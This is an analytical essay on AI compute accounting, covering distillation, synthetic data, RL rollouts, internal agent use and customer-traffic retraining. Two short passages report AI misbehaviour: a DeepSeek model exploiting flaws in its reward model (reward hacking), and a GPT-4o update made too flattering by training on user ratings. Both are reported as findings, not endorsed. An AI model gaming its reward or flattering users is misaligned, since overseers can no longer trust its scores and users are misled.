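The accounts for the whole organization should count every chip-hour once, in the month when the chip did the work. The teacher's training is then already in the accounts, and all of its generation goes under data generation. It is harder to work out how much compute one student took. The table below continues the example in which the filter keeps one sample in four, and assumes that the company trained the teacher on 20 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

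| What the figure includes | FLOP | Student training as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Student training only | 6 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Student training and the kept samples | 2.6 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Student training and all samples | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7% |
| The same, plus a fifth of the teacher's training | 1.34 × 10^25 | 4% |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 3.26 × 10^25 | 2% |

The largest figure is 54 times the smallest, and the range spans 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law.

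**Discarded samples.** There is a strong case for counting the compute used to generate samples that were later rejected, because the developer could not have selected the good samples without generating the rest. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that standards which leave out discarded work let developers hide substantial parts of a project. Samples that a filter rejected belong to data generation, while samples from a trial of a method that the team dropped belong to research experiments, but both count towards the self-improvement share.

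Casper and colleagues also want regulators to count the compute used to train the teacher. They describe a "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a teacher with a lot of compute, distils it into a student with little compute and reports only the student's run. The opposing argument is that the company has already used the teacher's compute and may have trained the teacher mainly to serve customers. If the teacher has several students, adding its full training compute to each student's total would also count that compute several times.

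A compromise is to assign the student a share of the teacher's training compute in proportion to its use of the teacher. If the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime and 20 trillion are for this student, the student's share is a fifth, as in the table. Nobody knows a model's lifetime output until it is retired, so the share has to be based on a forecast. The share also falls whenever the teacher gains customers, although nothing about the student has changed.

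It is easier to decide how to count the compute used to train a generator when the generator has no other use. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports separate chip-hours for training its generator, running it and pretraining the final model. In that case, the compute used to train the generator clearly counts toward producing the data.

The PleIAs team trained four models on SYNTH and assigned each a quarter of the compute used to generate the final corpus, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Training the 600-million-parameter model took another 843 GPU-hours, bringing its total to 2,379. If the team had trained only that model, the total would have been 6,988. Under this method, each additional model trained on the same data reduces the compute attributed to the earlier ones, so organizations should state how many models shared the data when they publish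 a figure.

The PleIAs team also trained two models of the same size on web text and Wikipedia, which took about 1,019 and 945 hours. The SYNTH model scored at least 16 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests. The paper describes this as a gain at equal compute, which is true if only the training runs are counted. If a quarter of the generation compute is included, the SYNTH model used more than twice as much compute as either of the others.

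### How the count changes the verdict on distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, studied this question systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' full output probabilities. In one set of experiments, the team distilled each of six teachers into students of different sizes, giving larger students less data to stay within fixed compute budgets. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of data and the teacher's error. Its predictions were typically off by about 1% or less.

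To compare distillation with ordinary training, they gave both the same compute budget. The cost of distillation was

3F(S) × D(S) + F(T) × [a × D(S) + b × 3D(T)]

F(S) and F(T) are the FLOP per token for one forward pass of the student and the teacher. D(S) and D(T) are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. Setting a to 1 includes the teacher's inference, and setting b to 1 includes its training. If F is 2N, the formula gives the same 6N and 2N terms as the worked example. The team used a more exact version of F because its models were small and its texts fairly long.

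If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student model than ordinary training does, up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that point, ordinary training catches up. If the budget must also cover the teacher's training and there is only one student, ordinary training always produces the better model. Whether distillation counts as efficient can therefore depend on whether the accounts include the compute used to train the teacher.

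The study also shows that the best split of compute between teacher and student changes with the budget, so an outsider cannot assume a fixed ratio. When all compute is counted, the best plan for a small student on a small budget spends most of the compute on training the teacher. On a very large budget, it divides most of the compute evenly between running the teacher and training the student.

Lambert and Luccioni measured a similar effect with a power meter on a single H100. They used a 32-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the smallest student, generating the data took 10.6 kilowatt-hours and training took 5.35. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original data took 6.30. Distillation therefore saved 0.95 kilowatt-hours per student in training, and the 10.6 spent on the teacher would pay for itself after about 11 students had shared the data. Their formula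 is

students needed = teacher energy / (ordinary training energy − distilled training energy)

The threshold is about 6 for the 7-billion student and between 2 and 3 for the 13-billion student. These thresholds cover only energy. The two larger students performed worse when distilled, keeping on average 79% and 85% of the teacher's quality, compared with 90% and 99% after ordinary fine-tuning. Reusing the data would lower the energy per student but would not close that gap. Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing one figure for the student alone and another for the whole process, and stating how much reuse is assumed. That seems the best available practice, because readers who disagree about how to count the teacher can each use the figure they need.

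### When the teacher belongs to another company

If the student's developer buys the teacher's output from another company, the compute in the worked example is split between two companies' accounts. The seller records 2 × 10^24 FLOP as serving, because the output went to an outside customer, and the buyer records 6 × 10^23 FLOP as training. Both have followed the rules, but the sum of their self-improvement totals omits the seller's share, which is 77% of the compute behind the student.

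The buyer can fix this with a separate line for purchased inference that gives the supplier, token count and price. *It's All Training* comes close, listing 81,264 calls to Gemini and 133 million output tokens next to its GPU-hours. Those output tokens equal about one for every 600 in the finished dataset, so Gemini probably added little to the total compute unless it is far larger than the models that wrote SYNTH.

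Where only the price is known, Casper and colleagues would allow an estimate based on the market value of compute. *SERA* puts the cost of one programming example made with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 at about $0.52. A hundred thousand examples would cost $52,000, enough to buy 26,000 chip-hours at $2 each. This is an upper limit on the compute used if the supplier makes a profit at that rate.

A developer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips to generate data should count the compute used for generation as its own. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train that model, because free resources are available to everyone and their records are often poor. They suggest still counting it if the developer itself released the model shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could release a half-finished model and then leave its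 training compute out of the final model's total.

This accounting fails if the buyer hides its purchases. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract training material from its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, such companies train directly on Claude's answers or use Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

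In Anthropic's accounts, those exchanges would have looked like ordinary serving. Even after discovering them, a company would struggle to separate them exactly, because the resellers mixed them with unrelated customers' requests. They should stay under serving, since they did nothing to improve Anthropic's own models, but readers could see from a note with the estimated volume that some serving compute produced training data for a competitor's models.

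Anthropic published no token or compute figures. A joint advisory on such campaigns by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) is only slightly more specific, citing billions of tokens across millions of exchanges for six companies. Even generous assumptions give a modest amount of compute. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges involved 50,000 tokens, read or written, and Claude had 200 billion active parameters, the total would be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025 and estimate that 22.6% went to final training runs. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, that share would pay for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than fifty times as much.

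The exchanges may have been much more valuable to MiniMax than their compute suggests, because the answers drew on all the research and training behind Claude. MiniMax could have needed fewer experiments as a result. Denain and Wu note that its final-run share was higher than OpenAI's 9.6%, as one would expect of a company that learns from the leaders. But the evidence is weak, because MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai, another Chinese company behind the frontier, had a share of only 12.3%. Anthropic also gave no dates for the campaign, so it may have happened after the period the spending figures cover.

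## Counting reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a model generates the material it learns from, whereas in distillation a separate model usually generates it. A reinforcement learning job therefore contains a large amount of inference. The way an organization labels that inference can determine whether most of the job's chip-hours appear as training.

### From problem to weight update

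Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 12 billion active parameters. Each round of reinforcement learning had three steps:

1. **Generate.** The model attempts 256 problems 16 times each, which gives 4,096 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens.
2. **Score.** A program scores each rollout, for example by comparing its answer with the known one or by running tests on the code it wrote.
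3. **Update.** The training program compares each score with the average for the same problem, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

The updated model generates the next rollouts, and the cycle repeats. A round took about 25 minutes.

The training program compares 16 attempts at the same problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and there is nothing to learn, so Prime Intellect's software discarded such groups. It also discarded rollouts generated by more than eight successive versions of the model. A long rollout can span several versions because new weights arrive before it finishes.

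### Why generation and updating often use separate chips

*OrchestrRL* (2026) explains that memory speed limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits updating. If the two steps take turns on the same chips, neither gets hardware that suits it. Taking turns also wastes time because a few rollouts run much longer than the rest. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes how most chips then sit idle until the slowest rollout finishes. With two groups of chips, one can keep generating while the other updates the weights from completed rollouts.

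Prime Intellect trained on 60 servers with eight H200 chips each, using 44 for generation and 16 for updates. The generation servers ran standard inference software, which companies also use to serve customers. Accounts that classified jobs by software would therefore record 73% of this training run as inference.

Other systems still share chips, as in *Avalon-M1* (2026), where every chip alternates between generating and updating. *CTRL* (2026) gives an example in which updating takes 39% of each round, switching between them takes 5%, and the remaining 56% is mainly generation. A ledger that labelled whole jobs would record all of this as training. Two companies doing the same work could therefore report anything from no inference to mostly inference, depending on how they arranged their chips.

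### The arithmetic per token

If generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, generation accounts for 25% of the FLOP in a run that trains once on every token it generates.

Generation takes a much larger share of chip-hours because it uses chips less efficiently. Suppose generation achieves 5% utilization and updating achieves 35%. Dividing the FLOP by the utilization gives 2/0.05 = 40 units of chip time for generation and 6/0.35 = 17 for updating, so generation takes 70%. If the run discards half the rollouts, it has to generate two tokens for each one it trains on:

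| | Generation FLOP | Update FLOP | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token used | 2N | 6N | 25% | 70% |
| Half discarded | 4N | 6N | 40% | 82% |

If k is the fraction of tokens kept, g is the utilization of generation and u is the utilization of updating, generation's shares are:

- of FLOP, 1 / (1 + 3k);
- of chip-hours, 1 / (1 + 3kg/u).

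The FLOP formula is the one for a teacher and student of equal size, since the model is in effect its own teacher.

Some methods need extra forward passes. In Prime Intellect's earlier *INTELLECT-2* project, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) ran each rollout through the model again on the training chips because the inference software's token probabilities weren't accurate enough. This extra pass adds 2N FLOP per token and lowers generation's share of FLOP from 25% to 20%.

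### The cost of scoring

Scoring a model's answers uses almost no AI-chip time when a program can check them, but the checks may still need many ordinary processors. INTELLECT-3's programming problems alone used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once to run the model's code, and an account of AI chips alone leaves this work out.

A second model can also do the scoring. If it has M parameters, it uses about 2M FLOP per token, which can be more than generation uses. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared several ways of scoring it in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* In the runs with the highest rewards, updates took about 72% of FLOP when rules supplied the score and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model did.

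Adding the scoring model's compute to the total nearly reproduces this drop. As Wilhelm and Kao point out, the drop does not mean that a model needs less learning when another model scores it. They trained only a small set of added weights and estimated that this took about 85% as much compute as a full update, or 5.1N FLOP per token. For a 3-billion-parameter model, updates take 15.3 billion FLOP per token and generation takes 6 billion, so updates account for 72% of the total. The scoring model adds 14 billion, which lowers their share to 43%.

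Scoring during the run belongs under post-training, along with the rollouts. Filtering problems by difficulty before the run stays under data generation, even though filtering during the run does much the same thing.

### How developers divide their chips

Published splits vary widely. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that operates a computer through its screen, reports an even split of 512 chips between generation and updating. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) shows that a software improvement can change the split. On eight chips, the original software ran fastest with two chips generating and six updating. The new version updates faster because it avoids repeating calculations for text that several rollouts share, and its best split was five generating and three updating. Generation's share of chips rose from 25% to 63%, although the job's purpose had not changed.

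| Training run or test | Chips generating | Chips updating | Generation's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 56 | 16 | 78% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-3 | 352 | 128 | 73% | Senghaas and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 160 | 64 | 71% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Test with a 14-billion-parameter model | 40 | 32 | 56% | *OrchestrRL* |
| Qwen-CUA | 256 | 256 | 50% | *Qwen-CUA* |

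These shares are based on reserved chips, including time spent waiting. Olmo 3's updating chips were idle about 75% of the time, so generation's share is higher if only active time counts. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 14 times as much compute as updating for the smaller model and 5 times as much for the larger. The smaller model's ratio follows from its 56 generating chips and the equivalent of 4 busy updating chips, but the same calculation for the larger model gives a ratio of 10. Generation therefore accounts for 71% of the larger model's reserved chip-hours, and for either 83% (at a ratio of 5) or 91% (at a ratio of 10) of its active chip-hours.

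Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation for INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as updating, or 82% of the total. By the 2N and 6N rule, the run would have trained on only about 7% of the tokens it generated, unless the ratio also includes other work. They name discarded rollouts as a main reason for the imbalance, and they expect it to grow as models attempt harder problems and succeed less often.

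Outside contributors generated the rollouts for INTELLECT-2 on their own computers, so an account limited to Prime Intellect's chips would leave out most of the run's compute. A separate line for contributed inference would solve this, like the one for output bought from another company's model.

### AlphaZero and games of self-play

The imbalance between generation and updating is older than language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, training on games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generated the games, while 64 second-generation chips trained the network. Almost 99% of the chips were therefore running inference solely to produce training data.

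Generation needed so many chips because AlphaZero searched ahead before each move. It ran 800 simulations, each of which followed a line of play and used the network to judge the resulting position. Chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. If each chip played one game at a time at the reported 40 milliseconds per move, 5,000 chips would have made about 4 billion moves and run the network roughly 3.2 trillion times. The training chips processed 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions. Even if training on a position took three times as much arithmetic as judging one, generation would have accounted for more than 99% of the total.

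Self-play suits board games because the rules determine which moves are legal, when the game ends and who won. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the games stay challenging.

Most of a language model's tasks have no such rulebook. Developers can create a kind of game by giving copies of the model different roles, such as one writing problems for another to solve, but they still need a reliable way to score the result. Most reinforcement learning for language models, including INTELLECT-3's, isn't self-play in this sense, because the problems come from a fixed collection and the model has no opponent.

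In self-play, the split between generation and training compute depends on what each copy of the model does. Suppose a model plays against a frozen earlier copy of itself, and training uses only the current model's side. If both sides write equally long texts, half the tokens aren't used for training, and generation takes 40% of FLOP. A third copy that reads and scores both sides adds another 4N for each token trained on, which brings the total to 14N and lowers the update share from 60% to 43%.

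The score can also be wrong, which can't happen in chess. DeepSeek found this when it trained with a reward model that scored answers for helpfulness. The rewards kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

### DeepSeek-R1's cost table

The supplement to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), published in *Nature*, gives that finding and the cost of training two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3's base model. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 also learned by imitating worked examples.

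| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Price at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours agree with the reported schedule. R1-Zero used 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 used the same number for about 80.

The table lists data creation separately but does not separate rollouts from updates. DeepSeek's software ran the generation, scoring and update programs in turn on the same chips, so the split can't be calculated from chip counts either. If generation took 70% of the time, as in the first worked example, R1-Zero's rollouts used about 71,000 GPU-hours. That is 14 times the GPU-hours listed for data creation, the only inference the table shows separately.

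The $294,000 also excludes the base model and preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older chips. Pretraining and context extension for the base model took 2.783 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Adding those hours brings the total for the two reasoning models to 2.93 million, or $5.86 million at the same price per hour.

### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

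The two reasoning models and their fine-tuning data used 5.3% as many GPU-hours as the base model. R1 and the data alone used 1.7%. The percentages would be smaller in FLOP. If every token is used, the utilization figures above give an average of 14% for reinforcement learning, compared with 35% for pretraining. The 5.3% in GPU-hours would then be about 2.1% in FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. That changed around September 2024, when developers found effective ways to scale up the training of reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth at that rate would soon exceed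 the supply of chips.

At least one developer has since passed that point. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a programming model built by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. Cursor said that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Such a comparison depends on whether post-training compute includes rollouts. If rollouts took 40% of post-training FLOP, total post-training compute would have to exceed pretraining compute by more than two-thirds for the updates alone to exceed pretraining.

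Research hasn't found a stable ratio for dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning. For a given model size, the best share for pretraining fell as the budget grew. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a much simpler network, the best share for reinforcement learning rose at first and then fell. The first paper's experiments are closer to what companies do, but neither result would let an outsider infer a company's rollout compute from its pretraining compute.

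### Whether rollouts count as training

There is a strong argument for counting rollouts as training compute, because a company generates them only because a training run needs them. This applies to discarded rollouts too, as it does to rejected samples of synthetic data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) takes this approach, counting both generation and updates when it compares the compute used by different training methods. If it counted only updates, a method that discarded nine of every ten rollouts would appear to use no more compute than one that learned from all of them.

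The opposing argument is that generating a rollout doesn't change the weights, and discarded rollouts never affect them. Generating rollouts and updating weights also need different hardware. INTELLECT-2's contributors could generate rollouts on consumer-grade chips connected over the internet, while updates ran on a central cluster. Anyone planning a data center, or trying to find out who could update a large model, needs a separate figure for update compute.

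Whether to count rollouts as training depends on the question. Including them shows how much compute an organization used to improve its models, which is what the self-improvement share measures. Counting only updates shows what operation the chips performed and what hardware the work required. Customer conversations that later become training material are harder to classify than rollouts because they served a customer first.

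The choice matters more as companies move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 10 million chip-hours a month, with 3 million for serving, and generation takes 70% of the chip-hours in reinforcement learning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 million | 1 million |
| Reinforcement learning: generation | 2.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
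| Serving | 3 million | 3 million |
| Training share, by operation | 42% | 28% |
| Self-improvement share, by purpose | 70% | 70% |

An overseer who saw only the training share might conclude that the company had shifted toward serving customers, although it still used 70% of its compute to improve its own models. Separate lines for generation, scoring and updates would prevent this mistake. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that researchers publish the same three figures and the total in FLOP. An organization that reports chip-hours should add a fourth line for waiting time.

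## Counting AI used by the organization's own staff and customer traffic reused for training

A rollout belongs to a training run, so anyone with the run's records can find it. Two other kinds of inference help an organization build better models but look like ordinary serving in the logs. One is internal use, where staff and AI agents run models to write research code, manage experiments and search for better algorithms. The other is customer traffic that the organization stores and later trains on.

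### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) values its own researchers' use of coding agents at the per-token list prices the company charges outside developers for API access. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day. According to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a second OpenAI report with the same title, published in November, put the October median at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000.

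In the September report, "researcher" means any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most but not all of their coding-agent use.

The dollar figures cover whatever those people asked agents to do. OpenAI reported that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Multiplying $2,400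 by any of these rates would not give the value of successful research, because the rates count tasks and a failed task may use more tokens than a successful one.

### From a daily figure to a yearly one

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 at list price. Assuming the compute costs OpenAI 40% of list price, the cost is $240,000. Anthropic's reported inference cost for 2025 was 60% of revenue. Using 60% would give $360,000, but some customers pay less than list price, so cost as a share of list price could be lower.

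| Measure, for one median researcher | Yearly figure |
|---|---|
| List price | $600,000 |
| Compute cost at 60% of list price | $360,000 |
| Compute cost at 40% of list price | $240,000 |
| Chip-hours, if $240,000 pays for chips at $2 an hour | 120,000 |
| Chip-hours, if it pays for chips at $5.45 an hour | 44,000 |

The 120,000 chip-hours are equivalent to about 14 chips running day and night.

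The $600,000 figure extends October's rate over a full year, and the median researcher has not used that much. The rate was changing quickly, as Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. October's median was 62% above September's, which implies about $1,480 a day in September. At $600 a day in August and 21 working days a month, the total for August through October is about $94,000. Use was modest at the start of the year, so the total for the twelve months to October is probably a little over $100,000. Projecting the growth forward would not give a better estimate, since twelve more doublings would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

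Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would also give the wrong total, because a few people use far more than the rest. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day each, and the next four-tenths at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the mean would be at least $3,260 a day. For every 1,000 researchers, that is at least $815 million a year at list prices, or $326 million at 40% of list prices. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's entire R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, so internal use is now large enough to need its own line in the accounts.

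### Why list price, cost and chip-hours disagree

The list price is what an outsider would pay, and OpenAI doesn't pay it for its own models. The headline of ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* blurs this distinction by calling the sum "a price the company appears willing to pay". Even customers may pay much less than list price. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison found that $200 of subscriptions had bought a month of coding-agent tokens worth $2,180 at API list prices.

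If chips are scarce and customers would have bought the same tokens at full price, the tokens' value at list prices approximates the sales the company gave up. That value is a poor measure of what the company spent and an even worse measure of how much hardware it used.

Prices also change. ITPro cites an index that put the price of tokens at over $2 per million in June 2026 and 99 cents by 5 September. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. A researcher whose use stayed at $2,400 a day could therefore be getting nearly twice as much done each quarter as in the one before. A shift to more expensive models can also raise the dollar figure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that such a shift could partly explain the rise in October.

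The mix of tokens matters as well. An agent works in many steps, and at each step the model needs the whole history of the task. The server can keep its earlier calculations in a cache instead of repeating them, and the company then charges less for that text. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a record of the company's prices, lists GPT-5.5 in August 2026 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 if they are cached, and $30 per million output tokens. The same $30 therefore buys very different amounts of arithmetic:

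| Bought with $30 | Tokens | Approximate arithmetic under the 2N rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 million | 2N × 1 million |
| New input | 6 million | 2N × 6 million |
| Cached input | 60 million | Close to none |

Chip-hours would give another ranking. Generating a token takes more chip time than reading one, so the million output tokens may occupy a chip for longer than the six million input tokens. Cached text needs little arithmetic but takes up memory that other requests could use.

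Agent runtime is no substitute for chip-hours either. The Rundown AI gives an average of about 46 hours of agent runtime per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), but that time includes waiting, as it does in tests of agents, and one group of chips can handle many agents at once. An organization that wants to add internal use to its training compute should measure chip-hours directly, then convert them to money at the price it uses for training.

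### AlphaEvolve

A small amount of internal inference can have a large effect on later training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) searches for better programs. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The search doesn't update Gemini's weights.

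AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split up large matrix multiplications in one part of the software that trains Gemini. This made that part 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that it had accounted for only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a key part of the attention calculation by 32% in one configuration, and found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

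For an example run of 8 million chip-hours, a 1% saving is 80,000 chip-hours, and every later run that uses the software also saves compute. The inference behind such a search could be tiny by comparison. Google DeepMind says that thousands of model responses are enough. Suppose a search needs 10,000 responses, each with 20,000 tokens read or written, from a model with 200 billion active parameters. That comes to 8 × 10^19 FLOP, whereas 1% of a 10^25-FLOP run is 10^23, more than a thousand times as much. Testing the candidate programs takes additional compute, which belongs under research experiments. Likewise, when an agent launches a training experiment, only the agent's own inference is internal use. An account that counted only agents' tokens would therefore miss most of the compute those agents use.

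By 2026, agents were also helping to design new models. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff still criticized agents' research judgment. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need, so the corresponding share of chip-hours could be much larger or smaller.

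### Dividing internal use by purpose

Only some internal use improves the organization's models, and sorting by department or tool does not separate it from the rest. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the work business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Codex also produced 99.8% of all output tokens generated inside the company, so sorting by tool would put lawyers' and researchers' use in the same category.

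A better test follows the output of each task to the place where someone first used it:

1. If it went into a model, its training data, or the software and experiments for developing models, the task is AI research.
2. Otherwise, if it changed something that outside users receive, the task is product engineering.
3. Anything else is office work or, in a few cases, other work.

The test settles most tasks quickly. Some need a ruling:

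| Task | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's agent writes a program to sort contracts | Office work | No model or product uses the program |
| An agent screens applicants for research jobs | Office work | Any benefit to research is indirect |
| An agent improves the scaffold of a coding agent | AI research | The AI system becomes more capable, although its weights stay the same |
| An agent speeds up inference software | Divided | The software generates rollouts and also answers customers |
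| A model tries to prove an open mathematical conjecture | Other work | The result goes to mathematicians, unless the organization also trains on it or uses it as an evaluation |

The inference-software case is common enough to need a formula. One can divide the task in proportion to the chip-hours the software runs for each purpose. If the software runs for 4 million chip-hours on rollouts and 3 million for customers, 57% of the task counts as AI research. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule needs similar treatment because it frees machines across all of Google's businesses. Google has also offered AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, and the searches they run with it count as serving.

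Each session needs a record of who started it, the project, the model and the chip-hours used. The most important entry is a link to the output's destination, such as a code repository, a training run or a document. Sessions that an agent starts should have the same label as the task that led to them, unless their output goes somewhere else. This matters because more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran, on average, at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

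Where the links are missing, a model can classify sessions by their content and people can check a sample. OpenAI similarly sorted agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research work: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring of runs had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a very small share. The phases describe the activity but don't identify its purpose. For example, "run" covers both training runs and serving.

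The division of internal use between AI research and other work can change the self-improvement share substantially. Suppose a company uses 10 million chip-hours in a month, with 5 million for training and experiments, 3 million for serving and 2 million for internal use. The share is 70% if all internal use counts as AI research and 50% if none does. If 1.2 million of the internal hours count as AI research under the test, the share is 62%.

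Staff use of AI also affects the comparison of internal inference with external deployment that Chan and colleagues propose as a sign of automated research. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use among active users at OpenAI rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Total internal inference could therefore have outgrown external deployment even if researchers had not changed how they worked.

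### Customer traffic that trains a model

Cursor, the maker of a programming editor, described a live case in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion also worked as a rollout, because the programmer's decision to accept or reject it supplied the score. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and staying silent scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score of a suggestion is

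0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%.

This method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each version to users before training the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

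Other companies use customer traffic less directly. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Whether a company uses the traffic directly or through ratings, it would have run the original inference anyway to answer the customer.

Suppose a company uses 10 million chip-hours in a month. Answering customers takes 3 million, and the company trains on answers that took 1.2 million of those. Storing and scoring the answers and retraining the model take another 200,000. All other work on its own models takes 6.8 million. The treatment of the customer traffic then determines the result:

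| Treatment | Improving own models | Serving | Self-improvement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in serving | 6.8 million | 3.2 million | 68% |
| Charge only the added work to training | 7.0 million | 3.0 million | 70% |
| Divide the reused answers, with a quarter to training | 7.3 million | 2.7 million | 73% |
| Charge all the reused answers to training | 8.2 million | 1.8 million | 82% |

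**Leaving everything in serving** is the simplest treatment. It suits a company that regards constant retraining as part of running its product, much as a search company regards updating its index. But retraining changes the model's weights, so it is training by any ordinary definition. A company that updated its model every two hours could use this rule to hide a large training program in its serving compute.

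Charging only the added work avoids that problem. The charge measures how much compute the company would save if it stopped learning from its customers. The company can meter this work and record it in the month it happens, even if the conversations are much older.

A weakness of this treatment is that a company can train on answers it generated for customers without counting the compute that produced them as self-improvement. Suppose a company uses 7 million chip-hours on improving its own models and 3 million on serving customers. If it replaces 1 million chip-hours of rollouts with existing customer traffic, its self-improvement share falls from 70% to 67%, although its model may learn just as much.

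Dividing the compute used for the answers between serving and training would correct for this. Accountants face the same problem with joint costs, as when a refinery makes petrol and diesel from the same oil. One method splits the joint cost in proportion to what each product would have cost alone. In the example, answering those customers took 1.2 million chip-hours. If generating equally useful rollouts would have taken 400,000, training's share is 0.4 / (1.2 + 0.4), or 25%, which moves 300,000 chip-hours from serving to training.

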